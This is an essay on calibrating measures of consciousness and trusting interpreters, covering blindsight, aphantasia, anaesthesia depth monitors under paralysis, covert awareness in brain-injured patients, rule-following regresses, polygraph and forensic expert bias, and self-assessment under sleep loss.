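The d′ standard rests on the rough principle that the better someone sees a thing, the more likely she is to be conscious of it. The report standard rests on a second rough principle, that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Michel proposes looking for a way of using reports that agrees with d′ in ordinary cases, where nobody doubts d′, and that also respects the second principle where d′ goes wrong. His example of d′ going wrong is blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex insist they see nothing in a part of the visual field, and Michel believes them, even though they can locate or identify objects there well above chance.

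Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but thinks he makes it look too easy to reach. After one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second. It can't be both, so we know even without a thermometer that the skin is wrong. Consciousness research rarely offers such contradictions. If two people report different experiences of the same picture, both may be right. Blindsight patients don't contradict themselves either, since they consistently deny seeing anything. Some researchers suspect that these patients have faint conscious vision and fail to acknowledge it, and Michel's two principles don't settle who is right. Mckilliam compares this to having two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining.

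Another worry is that behavioural and brain measures get their authority from reports, and so can never overrule them. Mckilliam answers both worries by looking for the best explanation of all the evidence. If reports and several physiological effects rise and fall together in many people, they probably have a common cause. When one person's report then disagrees with all the other evidence, and nobody can find a fault in the equipment, the most likely explanation may be that the person is mistaken.

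His worked example is visual imagery. Most people say that when they picture their house they have something like a weak visual experience, but some, known as aphantasics, say they have none. For a long time psychologists could not tell whether these people differed in their imagery or only in how they described it. Since 2018 several experiments have suggested that the difference is real. When a person looks at a red grid with one eye and a green grid with the other, she sees them alternately, and imagining the green one beforehand makes her more likely to see it first. Keogh and Pearson found almost no such effect in people who had reported having no imagery. In other studies aphantasics sweated less than other people in response to frightening stories, though not frightening pictures, and their pupils did not respond to imagined brightness. The results are not all consistent. People with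 low imagery scores still took longer to rotate a shape in their heads the further it had to turn, which psychologists had taken as a sign of imagery.

Mckilliam, who reports imagery, says that if he showed none of these effects, he would have to consider that he was wrong about his own experience. That seems reasonable, but the opposite case is harder. Someone might deny having imagery and still show all the effects, either because they are mistaken or because their imagery is unconscious. Mckilliam answers that people with unconscious imagery would be a third type, so researchers should find further differences in their brains and abilities. But a difference in the brain might concern how these people report their imagery rather than whether it is conscious, and someone would still have to decide which.

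Reports can also distort an instrument without anyone being mistaken. Mckilliam notes that one person may say "brief glimpse" where another says "no experience". Some people also say "seen" only when they are quite sure. Fahrenfort, in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, used simulations and two brain-recording experiments to examine how this caution affects studies that sort trials into "seen" and "unseen" afterwards. In the simulations, cautious answering made the measured effects larger, because a cautious subject puts only the strongest signals under "seen" and leaves many fairly strong ones under "unseen", which raises the average brain response in both groups. A researcher could then mistake partly conscious processing, which the subject was too careful to report, for strong unconscious processing. Michel, in *The Mismeasure of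 Consciousness*, uses "the problem of coordination" for the general difficulty of knowing whether a procedure measures what it is intended to measure.

People usually see a stimulus consciously when it is strong, so an ability that seems to require consciousness may only require a strong signal. Michel and Hakwan Lau therefore treat signal strength as a confound. Eric Schwitzgebel rejects that claim in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, though he finds Michel's broader criticism of the usual markers of consciousness convincing. He recommends that criticism to anyone who would infer that an animal is conscious because it can learn in a way that is associated with consciousness in humans.

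### Could a perfect instrument overrule a sincere report?

Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary instrument called the cerebroscope. In *Cerebroscopes*, Harnad (1995) described it to his students as a thermometer for mental states that correctly registers whatever a person is feeling. Suppose it shows that a man is not in pain, but he says, apparently sincerely, that he is.

Kurt Baier argued in 1962 that if a reliable pain-detecting instrument contradicted a man's report about whether he was in pain, an observer might conclude that the man was lying, but never that he was mistaken. Baier found it inconceivable that someone could be sincerely mistaken about being in pain. Such an instrument is reliable only in the sense that it agrees with truthful reports, so it can't have more authority than they do.

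David Armstrong replied the following year that being in pain and believing that one is in pain are distinct states, and that either could occur without the other. If brain science were advanced enough, a technician might find the brain state that goes with the sincere belief but not the one that goes with pain. She would then have good evidence that the person was honestly mistaken about being in pain.

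Richard Rorty argued in 1970 that the man's authority comes from social practice. We treat sincere reports of pain as final because we have no accepted procedure for overruling them. If cerebroscopes proved reliable for long enough, people might let the readings overrule such reports, much as they came to trust thermometers over how warm something felt. Rorty held that this kind of authority is what marks a state as mental, so he drew the odd conclusion that we would then have no mental states in the old sense.

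Doctors already overrule some patients' reports of their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, which follows damage to the visual areas of the brain, have profoundly impaired sight but deny it and describe scenes they have made up. Mckilliam observes that nobody stays neutral about these patients. Their case supports Armstrong's view that people can be mistaken about their own experience. However, they are also wrong about the room around them, so their mistakes are easier to detect than those of someone who is wrong only about his pain.

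One of Harnad's students suggested that the problem might disappear as it did for heat, which once seemed a separate property of matter and turned out to be the motion of molecules. Harnad doubted it. That discovery left nothing about heat to explain, just as knowing the anatomy and physiology leaves nothing to explain about a heartbeat. With the cerebroscope, he thought, we could have every fact about the brain and would still have to take on faith that the instrument was measuring experience. The comparison with thermometry is weakest here, because physicists eventually had a theory of temperature they could use to choose between thermometers, whereas consciousness researchers have several theories and tend to choose measures that fit the one they hold.

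Trujillo (2003), in *Are verbal reports all we will ever have*, imagines a more ambitious device that would let one person have another's experiences. He writes that an observer who experienced red while the subject reported green would know the subject was lying. Anyone who doubted the observer could use the device themselves. But someone must first establish that the device transmits red as red, and Trujillo proposes doing this by comparing the observer's experience with the subject's, which would require asking them both.

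### Awake, with the reading of an anaesthetised patient

Anaesthetists use a real instrument for a similar purpose, the bispectral index (BIS) monitor. It analyses electrical activity picked up on the patient's forehead and produces a number from 0 to 100. The usual target for general anaesthesia is below 60. Patients who have also had a muscle relaxant need such a monitor most, because they couldn't move if they woke up.

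In 2015 Peter Schuller and colleagues gave muscle relaxants, and no anaesthetic, to ten volunteers. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an article in an anaesthesia newsletter, reports that all ten worked in anaesthesia. A tight cuff on one arm kept the drug out of the forearm, so they could signal by hand that they were awake. The study solved the calibration problem for this one condition, since nobody disputes that a person who has had no anaesthetic and answers questions is awake.

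The newsletter's sequel, *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, reports that the BIS still fell, to a median of 66 with the relaxant suxamethonium and 73 with the relaxant rocuronium. Those medians are above the target for anaesthesia, but the lowest values on the two models of monitor were 44 and 47, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes. The ordinary brain trace hardly changed, apart from losing the interference from muscles and eye movements. In an earlier study, from 2003, three researchers paralysed themselves, and their lowest readings on an older version of the monitor were between 9 and 64.

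Schuller's team suspected that the monitor needed muscle activity to produce a waking number. The electrical signals of the face and scalp muscles overlap with those of the brain, and muscle tension accompanies wakefulness in people who can move. An index that picks up muscle activity can therefore track wakefulness in those people but fail in patients who cannot move, for whom it is the only guide.

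The team then played its recordings of brains known to have been awake into other makes of monitor. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, found that the main index fell below 60 in eight of nine trials with rocuronium and nine of ten with suxamethonium. They replayed each recording 30 times and did not always get the same result, so this monitor would have failed Regnault's test even when compared only with itself. With a third make, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, found that the consciousness index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials. They warn that studies of patients who were not given muscle relaxants can mislead anaesthetists who use these drugs.

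*Part 2* of the newsletter article gives reasons to keep the BIS monitor. At least six clinical trials, which didn't exclude muscle relaxants, have found that using the monitor reduces the number of patients who wake during surgery. An attempt to reconstruct its secret algorithm found no deliberate use of muscle signals. In people already sedated to a BIS of 40 to 50, a muscle relaxant made little difference to the number. These findings are compatible with the volunteers' results, because a monitor can prevent some awakenings by showing a high number when a patient is waking and still show a low number for another patient who is awake. For an anaesthetist with a paralysed patient, a high reading is therefore a good reason to act, but a low reading is weak evidence that the patient is unconscious.

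### Sixty patients who answered in the scanner

Patients with severe brain injury often cannot report their mental states as volunteers can. Doctors have traditionally judged these patients' awareness by their movements, such as following a command at the bedside.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled data on 353 adults from six centres, collected between 2006 and 2023. Examiners who did not know the scan results tested each patient at the bedside on a standard scale. Within a week of this test, researchers also asked the patients to carry out tasks such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while a scanner (fMRI) or scalp electrodes (EEG) recorded their brain activity. A response counted only if it passed statistical thresholds meant to keep false alarms rare.

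Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60, or 25%, responded in the brain recordings. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 article on these patients, says that up to one in four of those diagnosed as unresponsive may do so. But among patients diagnosed as in a coma or vegetative state, the figure was a little lower, at 28 of 140, or 20%. The other 101 patients had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

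The study's second result received less attention but matters more for calibration. Another 112 patients did follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, yet only 43 of them (38%) responded in the recordings. The test therefore missed 69 people who had shown that they could understand. Even among healthy volunteers, on whom the centres had tested their methods, the success rate ranged from 70% to 100%. The tasks require patients to sustain mental effort for minutes, and their condition fluctuates.

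A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a silent patient can follow commands at 30%, and that the test misses 62% of such patients but never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance is still about 21%. If the 38% detection rate also applied to the 241 silent patients, about 156 of them could follow commands, though only 60 responded. Nobody knows whether the rate applies to them, because it comes from patients who could show what they understood.

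Patients who had both types of recording did better than those who had one:

| | One method used | Both methods used |
|---|---|---|
| No command-following at the bedside | 24 of 162 responded (15%) | 36 of 79 responded (46%) |
| Command-following or speech at the bedside | 18 of 69 responded (26%) | 25 of 43 responded (58%) |

Two attempts give a patient two chances to succeed, though they also give the test two chances of a false alarm, and nobody assigned patients to the groups at random. The two methods hardly agreed about which patients responded. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.02 and 0.04. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness fluctuated between tests or that the methods pick up different things. Frequent false alarms would produce the same pattern. The researchers have good reasons for thinking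 them rare, but to count them directly they would need a group of patients known to be unaware, and finding such patients is what the test is for. (Statisticians can sometimes estimate a test's accuracy without ground truth, but only by making other assumptions.)

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same circle in physics. Around 1970 Joseph Weber, an American physicist, announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate very slightly as a wave passes. Other groups built bars and found nothing. Weber could reply that their detectors were not good enough. To judge whose detector was better, physicists would want to know whether there were waves to find, but the detectors had been built to settle that question. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that no experimental result could break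 it, and that the physicists ended the dispute by a kind of social negotiation in which Weber lost his credibility.

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that the physicists had a better method, which was to give a bar a small electrical push of known energy and see whether the apparatus registered it. Weber's critics did this, and their way of analysing the data picked out the pushes better than Weber's did. Collins answered that a substitute signal tests a detector only if it affects the detector in the same way as the real thing, and nobody had a real gravitational wave to compare it with. Weber argued that the waves might differ in form from the pushes and suit his analysis better. But Franklin pointed out that Weber's critics had also tried his analysis on their own data and still found nothing.

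Collins is right that calibrating with a substitute depends on judging how similar it is to what it stands in for, but that judgement need not be arbitrary or merely social. Physicists understood how a metal bar responds to a push, and Weber's suggestion about the form of gravitational waves was specific enough for his critics to test.

Schuller's recordings are also substitute signals, and rather good ones, because they come from people who were awake while their muscles were paralysed. The one difference is that a patient who wakes during an operation usually has some anaesthetic in the blood, and the volunteers had none. Researchers could remove this difference by giving volunteers a light dose of anaesthetic along with the paralysing drug and asking them to respond with the cuffed arm.

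The gap is much wider for the brain-injured patients. The centres tested their methods on healthy people imagining tennis, but a damaged brain may produce a different signal from the same effort, or may not manage the effort. Bodien and colleagues cite one kind of evidence that doesn't depend on patients' brains resembling healthy ones. In earlier studies, unresponsive patients who had shown a hidden response recovered faster and were in better condition a year later. The recordings had therefore picked up something real about these patients, which may have been awareness or just a less damaged brain that was going to recover anyway.

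## Interpreting a reading and checking the interpreter

Competent people can reach opposite conclusions from the same brain recording. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 3 of 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative had followed instructions to imagine moving a hand or their toes. The evidence came from scalp electrodes and a computer program that tried to tell which movement the patient was imagining. According to *A Feasibility Study of an Improved Procedure for Using EEG*, a later paper by another team, the program was right 61–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013) examined the same recordings again in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* and found no evidence that any of the patients had done the task.

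They kept the program's output but changed the test of whether its score was better than chance. Cruse's team had treated the trials as independent, like coin tosses. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 61 or more times in only about 2% of attempts, so 61 correct answers out of 100 would be hard to attribute to luck. But if the patient's neck muscles tense for a minute and then relax, neighbouring trials will resemble each other for reasons unrelated to imagery, and the program will get them right or wrong in batches. If the 100 trials are worth only 25 independent ones, a score of 61% or better will occur by luck roughly one time in seven.

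Cruse's team also made an assumption about blocks of trials, which alternated between the hand task and the toe task. The team trained the program on all but one hand block and the toe block next to it, then tested it on those two. A slow drift in the recording that matched the alternation could then be mistaken for a difference between hand and toe. Goldfine and colleagues instead tested the program on every possible pair of blocks. The recordings of all three "positive" patients failed a check on the independence of trials, and two also failed a check on the blocks. Healthy volunteers' recordings usually passed both. Without the two assumptions, the analysis still detected the volunteers' imagery but not the patients'.

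Critics also complained that Cruse's team had tested 16 patients without correcting for the extra chances of a false alarm. Discover's *Another Scuffle In The Coma Ward* quotes the reply that no group in the field routinely made such a strict correction with patients, "including the critics themselves". That describes common practice but doesn't quite answer the complaint. The complaint is still weaker than it looks, because if each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, 16 unaware patients would produce at least one positive more than half the time, but three or more only about 4% of the time.

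*The Lancet* asked referees to judge the reanalysis, and they disagreed too. One accepted that the independence assumption was the flaw. Another called the original statistics appropriate and the new ones prone to bias, without saying why. A clinician among them thought the real test of any diagnostic method was whether it predicted patients' outcomes. Goldfine's team seems to have the stronger argument, because it checked the assumptions on the patients' own data. It did not show that the patients were unaware, though, since a damaged brain might register imagery in a way neither analysis detects. Both teams drew on the same grant, so an outsider can't easily settle the matter by looking at who funded them.

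An editor in this position might want a rule for reading such recordings, or might want to know which of these people to trust. Either wish can lead to a regress, and the two regresses are easy to confuse. The first arises because a rule seems to require another rule for applying it, even if everyone applying it is rested, sober and brilliant. The second arises because someone seems to have to vouch for the interpreter, however clear the rule is.

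### Carroll's tortoise

Lewis Carroll gave the regress of rules its classic statement in a humorous dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1895. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction, also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the dialogue drew no response in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers have discussed it widely since.

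In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise gives Achilles a small piece of Euclid to write down, which amounts to this:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise grants C, but points out that somebody might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

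Achilles goes wrong at C by treating the step from A and B to Z as another thing to believe, when it is something to do. Logicians now list a formal system's axioms separately from its rules of inference, and a system with axioms but no rules proves nothing beyond the axioms. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded from the story that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

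The same goes for reading a brain trace. A trainee might read in a manual that slow waves of a certain shape mean sleep, agree that the trace in front of her has waves of that shape, and still ask what she should conclude. She needs practice in reading traces. An extra line in the manual, saying that if slow waves mean sleep and these are slow waves then this is sleep, would not help her.

### A rule that nobody has to interpret

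A sceptic can go further and ask what settles which rule a person is following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the best-known version of this challenge, from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, I say 125. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" I have always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In that case I should answer 5. All my past sums fit both functions. If I reply that I learned a general instruction for adding, the sceptic says that its words can have a deviant meaning too.

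The same doubt can be raised about a doctor who has read 500 traces. Perhaps by "asleep" she has meant asleep for the first 500 traces and awake for any after that. Her record can't rule this out, and neither can the textbook she learned from, since its words can be reinterpreted in the same way.

Kripke's sceptic grants that my memory and reasoning are faultless, and challenges me to find any fact that, even then, makes one answer right. Whether the doctor is tired or drunk is a separate question, so settling one would not settle the other.

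Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to live with the argument. In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows itself in what we call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. John McDowell complained that Kripke had paid too little attention to this remark. The regress starts only if understanding a rule always means putting another formulation beside it, which people seldom do. A teacher shows a trainee dozens of traces and corrects her mistakes, and after a while she looks at a new one and says "asleep". If someone asks how she knows, she can point to the waves. If someone asks how she knows that "slow waves" covers these, she can only give more examples, but she needs no further justification.

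Trained practice therefore ends the regress of rules without a further check. No further rule for applying the rule was needed, so none is missing. By contrast, stopping at an unchecked sensor leaves something to examine, because the sensor may be faulty.

Practice doesn't make every answer right, however. Kripke objected to the idea that what I mean is just what I am disposed to say, because a disposition concerns what I will do, while a rule concerns what I should do. A doctor at the end of a double shift may be disposed to call a drowsy trace "alert", but she would be misreading it. Whether she is too tired to read traces correctly tonight is a question about her fitness.

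### Psychiatrists before and after the manual

Different groups can also train people in different practices. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes a joint American and British project from about fifty years ago, which found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose a mood disorder. Presumably neither group doubted that it knew how to use the word "schizophrenia", yet the same patient might have received different diagnoses in the two countries.

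Psychiatrists responded with more explicit rules. From the third edition of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-III, a diagnosis required a certain number of symptoms from a list. The field trials of the fifth edition measured whether patients would receive the same diagnosis twice. For major depression, *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.28, a level described as "questionable". This suggests that vague rules were not the only cause of disagreement.

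The formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30, they would agree on 58 patients by chance alone. A kappa of 0.28 means that they agree on about 70, but of the 30 patients one psychiatrist diagnoses with depression, the other gives only 15 the same diagnosis.

Some of this disagreement may come from the patients, who can feel different or tell a different story at a second interview. Goldfine and Cruse worked from the same recordings, but two psychiatrists can get different answers from the same patient because the answers depend on how they ask. Depression is also only one diagnosis, and the trials were meant to test whether the new criteria were feasible and useful in the clinic as well as reliable. Still, the figure is about what Carroll's joke would lead one to expect.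 A list can usefully settle whether tiredness counts as a symptom of depression, but someone must then decide whether this patient is tired in the relevant way.

### The regress of competence

Even if the rule for interpreting a reading is settled, the person applying it may be unreliable. For example, an operator might work the night shift in a power station's control room with electrodes under his cap. At four in the morning, a doctor who has been awake since the previous morning reads the trace and says he is alert. The station manager has to decide whether to rely on her.

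A cautious manager might adopt this rule:

1. Nobody should rely on a verdict unless someone has verified that the interpreter who gave it was fit.

He will also find it hard to deny this:

2. Whoever verifies an interpreter's fitness does so by giving a verdict, and is therefore an interpreter too.

So the manager asks a supervisor to examine the doctor. The supervisor talks to her, gives her a few old traces to read and passes her. The rule applies to the supervisor's verdict too, because a check that nobody should rely on doesn't verify anything. Someone must therefore have examined the supervisor, and if that was the medical director, someone must have examined the medical director.

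Call the doctor's verdict v₀, the verdict on the doctor v₁, the verdict on the supervisor v₂, and so on, and write R(v) for "it is right to rely on v". The two premises give

R(v₀) → R(v₁) → R(v₂) → …

with no last term. People have given only a finite number of verdicts, so the series must at some point return to one it has already used, which is the loop in the general trilemma. The doctor and the supervisor might pass each other, for example, and two drunk people could manage that. If the manager also insists that each examination must be over before the person examined gives a verdict, even the loop is impossible. It then follows that nobody should ever have relied on any verdict about anybody's state.

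Something in the argument must be wrong, but premise 2 holds even if a machine tests the doctor's reactions and locks her out when she is slow. Somebody had to choose the cut-off and decide that slow reactions go with misread traces, so the test still depends on a person's earlier verdict. Replacing the doctor with an AI system would not avoid this, since someone would have to judge that the system was fit. If the doctor vouched for herself, that would also be a verdict, and it would come from someone who has been awake for a day.

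Moving the verdict to an engineer who sets a cut-off does help, though, because the engineer can choose it when rested and colleagues can review the choice for weeks. The job can also get easier from one step to the next. Reading a brain trace takes years of training, but a clerk could check a doctor's readings of forty old recordings by matching them against the answers on file. An examiner needn't be as capable as the person examined, because fitness is always fitness for some task. The series of checks still has no end, but a manager would have less to worry about at each step.

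### The strict rule and a weaker one

That leaves premise 1, the strict rule, which the argument depends on much more than it first appears. The rule sounds like common sense because it is close to a true claim, that a verdict is worth relying on only if the interpreter is fit. That claim produces no regress, because the doctor can be rested and competent without anyone having checked. The regress appears only if the interpreter must have been verified as fit, and the verifier must have been verified too.

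A defender of the strict rule will say that the manager can know the doctor is fit only if somebody has verified it, so for him the two conditions are the same. Reliabilists face a similar complaint, that unverified reliability is no use to a person who has to decide. I think the complaint proves less here, because the manager can have reasons to expect the doctor to be right even though nobody has examined her. He may know that doctors at this station have read traces for years without serious error, and that she is talking sensibly. These reasons also rest on earlier observations by people whom nobody examined at the time, so they won't satisfy someone who holds the strict rule, but rejecting them on that ground assumes the rule that is in dispute.

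The alternative is to rely on a verdict unless there is reason to doubt it, much as Chisholm treats memory and the senses as innocent until proven guilty. Under this weaker rule, the manager accepts the doctor's reading and goes back to work. If the doctor slurs her words, he has a reason for doubt and calls the supervisor. If the supervisor seems well, he stops checking. Each further check requires a particular reason, and there are usually no such reasons after a step or two.

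Most people treat their doctors and opticians this way, and it avoids the absurd conclusion. But the manager may have "no reason for doubt" either because he was in a position to notice a problem and saw none, or because he didn't look. The weaker rule is reliable only if an unfit interpreter is likely to show signs of being unfit. Drunkenness has a fair chance of showing, but some faults are much harder to notice. Experimenters have found two of these by giving professionals the same material under different conditions.

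### Examiners who had heard about a confession

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a suspect answers questions. Under the usual method, the examiner compares the reaction to a question about the crime with the reaction to a vaguer one, such as whether the suspect has ever taken something that wasn't theirs. A stronger reaction to the question about the crime counts as evidence of deception. Police examiners in Israel gave each comparison a mark between −3 and +3 and added them up. They read a total of +6 or more as no deception, −6 or less as deception, and anything in between as inconclusive.

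In *The role of prior expectations in polygraph examiners decisions*, Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar followed up two experiments they had published in 1994. In one of those experiments, they gave ten police examiners charts from 14 real cases. Other examiners had scored the same charts without any hint and found them inconclusive. For each chart, they told the examiner either that the suspect had later confessed or that someone else had. Each examiner scored seven charts with each story, and each chart went to five examiners with one story and five with the other.

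| What the examiners heard | No deception | Inconclusive | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect had confessed | 6 | 61 | 3 |
| Someone else had confessed | 15 | 55 | 0 |

Most verdicts stayed inconclusive, so the raw scores show the effect better than the categories do. For 13 of the 14 charts, the average score was more favourable when the examiners believed someone else had confessed, and the average gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation. Both experienced and newer examiners showed the effect, although the one examiner who seemed immune was experienced and the one most easily swayed had little experience.

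In the other experiment, the same examiners scored 12 charts that each clearly indicated guilt or innocence, and the stories made almost no difference. When the charts looked innocent, the examiners cleared the suspect in 28 of 30 judgements if they expected innocence and 29 of 30 if they expected guilt. In the later study, seven experienced examiners each carried out full examinations of four people suspected of cheating on an aptitude test. All the suspects were innocent, but each examiner believed that two of the four were probably guilty. The examiners' final judgements were unrelated to their expectations. Full examinations are closer to real work than scoring old charts, but with only 28 of them, the study could have missed a modest effect.

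So expectations seem to matter mainly when the chart is ambiguous, which is unfortunately when people most want an expert. The examiners may still have been reasonable. A confession is good evidence of guilt, and an examiner asked whether the suspect did it would be right to take it into account. The problem comes later, if an investigator treats the examiner's verdict as separate evidence from the confession and so counts the confession twice.

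An investigator who received one of these scores would have had no reason to doubt it, because the examiner was sober, trained and following a numerical procedure. The Israeli police already took the sensible precaution of having a second examiner score the charts without knowing the case and discussing any disagreement. This removes one source of error whoever the second examiner is, and it needs no third examiner to vouch for the second, but it doesn't verify that either examiner is fit.

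### Experts who knew who had hired them

In court, loyalty to one side may sway an expert's judgment, as a confession swayed the polygraph examiners. In an experiment published in 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues gave forensic experts the same case files to score, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts' scores leaned towards the side they believed had hired them. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* calls this "adversarial allegiance". It says the findings shocked forensic evaluators, but doubts that they have had any appreciable effect.

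Most studies of experts' partiality look at real cases, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that they can't explain why the partiality occurs. Lawyers may pick experts who already see things their way, so the bias may exist before the hiring. In Murrie's experiment, the researchers decided which side each expert would believe they were working for, so that belief must have moved the scores. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) suggests some ways this could happen. Being hired may make an expert feel part of a team, and something like tunnel vision may draw attention to the evidence that suits the team.

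This bias may not be visible in any single report. A judge who reads only the prosecution expert's report sees a qualified person using a recognised instrument, and can detect the bias only by comparing the scores with those of an expert hired by the other side. Asking experts whether they are biased probably won't help much, because they see bias more readily in their colleagues than in themselves. When researchers surveyed them about remedies, they recommended willpower and introspection.

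These findings give reason to doubt readings made in certain types of situation, even when no particular expert is under suspicion. Being hired by one side tends to shift an expert's scores, and expectations can influence how an expert reads an ambiguous chart. A person following the weaker rule should therefore routinely ask for a second reading in such situations, and can go on trusting the same experts elsewhere.

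### Where the absence of doubt is not enough

The stakes may be too high for the weaker rule even when an interpreter's faults would usually show. Suppose one night-shift doctor in a hundred is unfit in a way nobody notices, and a brief examination costing £50 would always reveal it. If a wrong verdict from an unfit doctor costs £1,000, examining every doctor wastes money, because each £50 examination avoids an average loss of only £10. At £5,000 the average loss equals the price of the examination, and in a power station the loss could be millions. The manager has no doubts about the doctor in any of these cases, but in the last one he should examine the doctor anyway, and perhaps the supervisor too, though the case for each further check weakens as the chance of a remaining error falls.

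A deceiver is harder to deal with, because a good one gives no reason for doubt. If an honest interpreter and a dishonest one would look the same, looking normal is no evidence of honesty, and under a rule that trusts everyone who looks normal, the dishonest one knows what to imitate. Bruce Blair never meant any harm, but an examiner could not have told from his manner that he had worked out how to launch his missiles without authorisation. Hering, by contrast, drew attention to himself by asking an honest question. Where someone has a motive to deceive, it is sensible to look for signs that the person can't control, or to ensure that the decision doesn't rest on a single interpreter's verdict.

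The weaker rule also fails when a cause affects everyone at once. People usually notice that an interpreter is unfit by comparing her with others, or with themselves. If carbon monoxide leaks into the control room, the operator, the doctor and the manager all become confused, and none of them looks odd to the rest. The comparison also fails when the interpreters share a method. A second study by Cruse and colleagues used four electrodes where the earlier one had used 25, and its results matched. The second result is not fully independent support for the first, because both studies used the same statistical approach. If the trials in the second study's recordings were not independent either, the same mistake could have produced both results, and Goldfine and colleagues extended their doubts to that study.

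A team exposed the problem by analysing the recordings on different assumptions, much as British psychiatrists gave American ones something to compare their diagnoses with. A disagreement of this kind shows that at least one party is wrong, but not which one, and the British and American diagnoses of schizophrenia could both have been mistaken.

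## Checking one's own state

The station manager could also ask the doctor whether she is fit to read the trace. She has been present for her whole shift, and nobody else can feel how tired she is. If her answer were good enough, the chain could end with her, and nobody would have to examine the supervisor or the medical director. But she would answer with the same tired brain she uses to read the trace. If tiredness also dulls her sense of how tired she is, she may say "I'm fine" as readily when it is false as when it is true.

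### Two weeks of short nights

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania measured how far this happens when people sleep too little. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes how 36 healthy adults lived in the laboratory for 20 days. After three ordinary nights, the volunteers spent four, six or eight hours in bed on each of the next 14 nights. Every two hours while awake, they took a ten-minute button-pressing test of alertness. The researchers counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse.

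*Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) reports that on the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses over nine tests and the four-hour group averaged 70. Lapses in both groups kept increasing almost in a straight line until the end of the fortnight, when they were about as frequent as in people who had gone between one and three nights without any sleep. The volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed. At the end, when they were performing worst, both groups said they felt only slightly sleepy. Perhaps people judge their sleepiness against the previous few days, which would make a slow decline hard to notice.

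Van Dongen and colleagues also measured theta waves, which researchers use as a marker of sleepiness, in 18 of the volunteers. The waves did not increase in step with the sleep people had lost, so a brain recording would not have corrected the volunteers' judgments of their own state.

People who miss a whole night of sleep know that something is wrong. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) kept 91 people awake for a night and let another 91 sleep. The next day, the typical sleepiness rating was 7 or 8 out of 9 in the sleepless group and 3 to 5 in the rested group. The sleepless group also gave themselves lower marks on five short mental tests. Of their marks, 51% were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% for the rested group.

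However, hardly anyone could tell how well they had done. Sundelin and colleagues checked whether people placed themselves on the same side of the median as their actual score. The ratings were correct 55% of the time in the sleepless group and 59% in the rested group, compared with about 50% for guessing. This measure is blunt because it compares people with one another and not with their own best performance. The rested group was also so close to chance that sleep loss had little room to make self-assessment worse.

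Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the doctor missed a night's sleep, and she then rates her own performance at or above the median. If she is like these volunteers, that chance falls only to about 43%. Asking how sleepy she feels would tell him more, unless she has been short of sleep for weeks. He would probably do best to ask when she last slept and for how long.

### Patients who say they have moved an arm

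After a stroke, some people are paralysed on one side and don't know it. Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914 after seeing two such patients, according to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports that patients may say they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. In a common examination, the doctor asks the patient to touch the doctor's hand with his paralysed hand and then asks whether he has done it, and some patients say yes.

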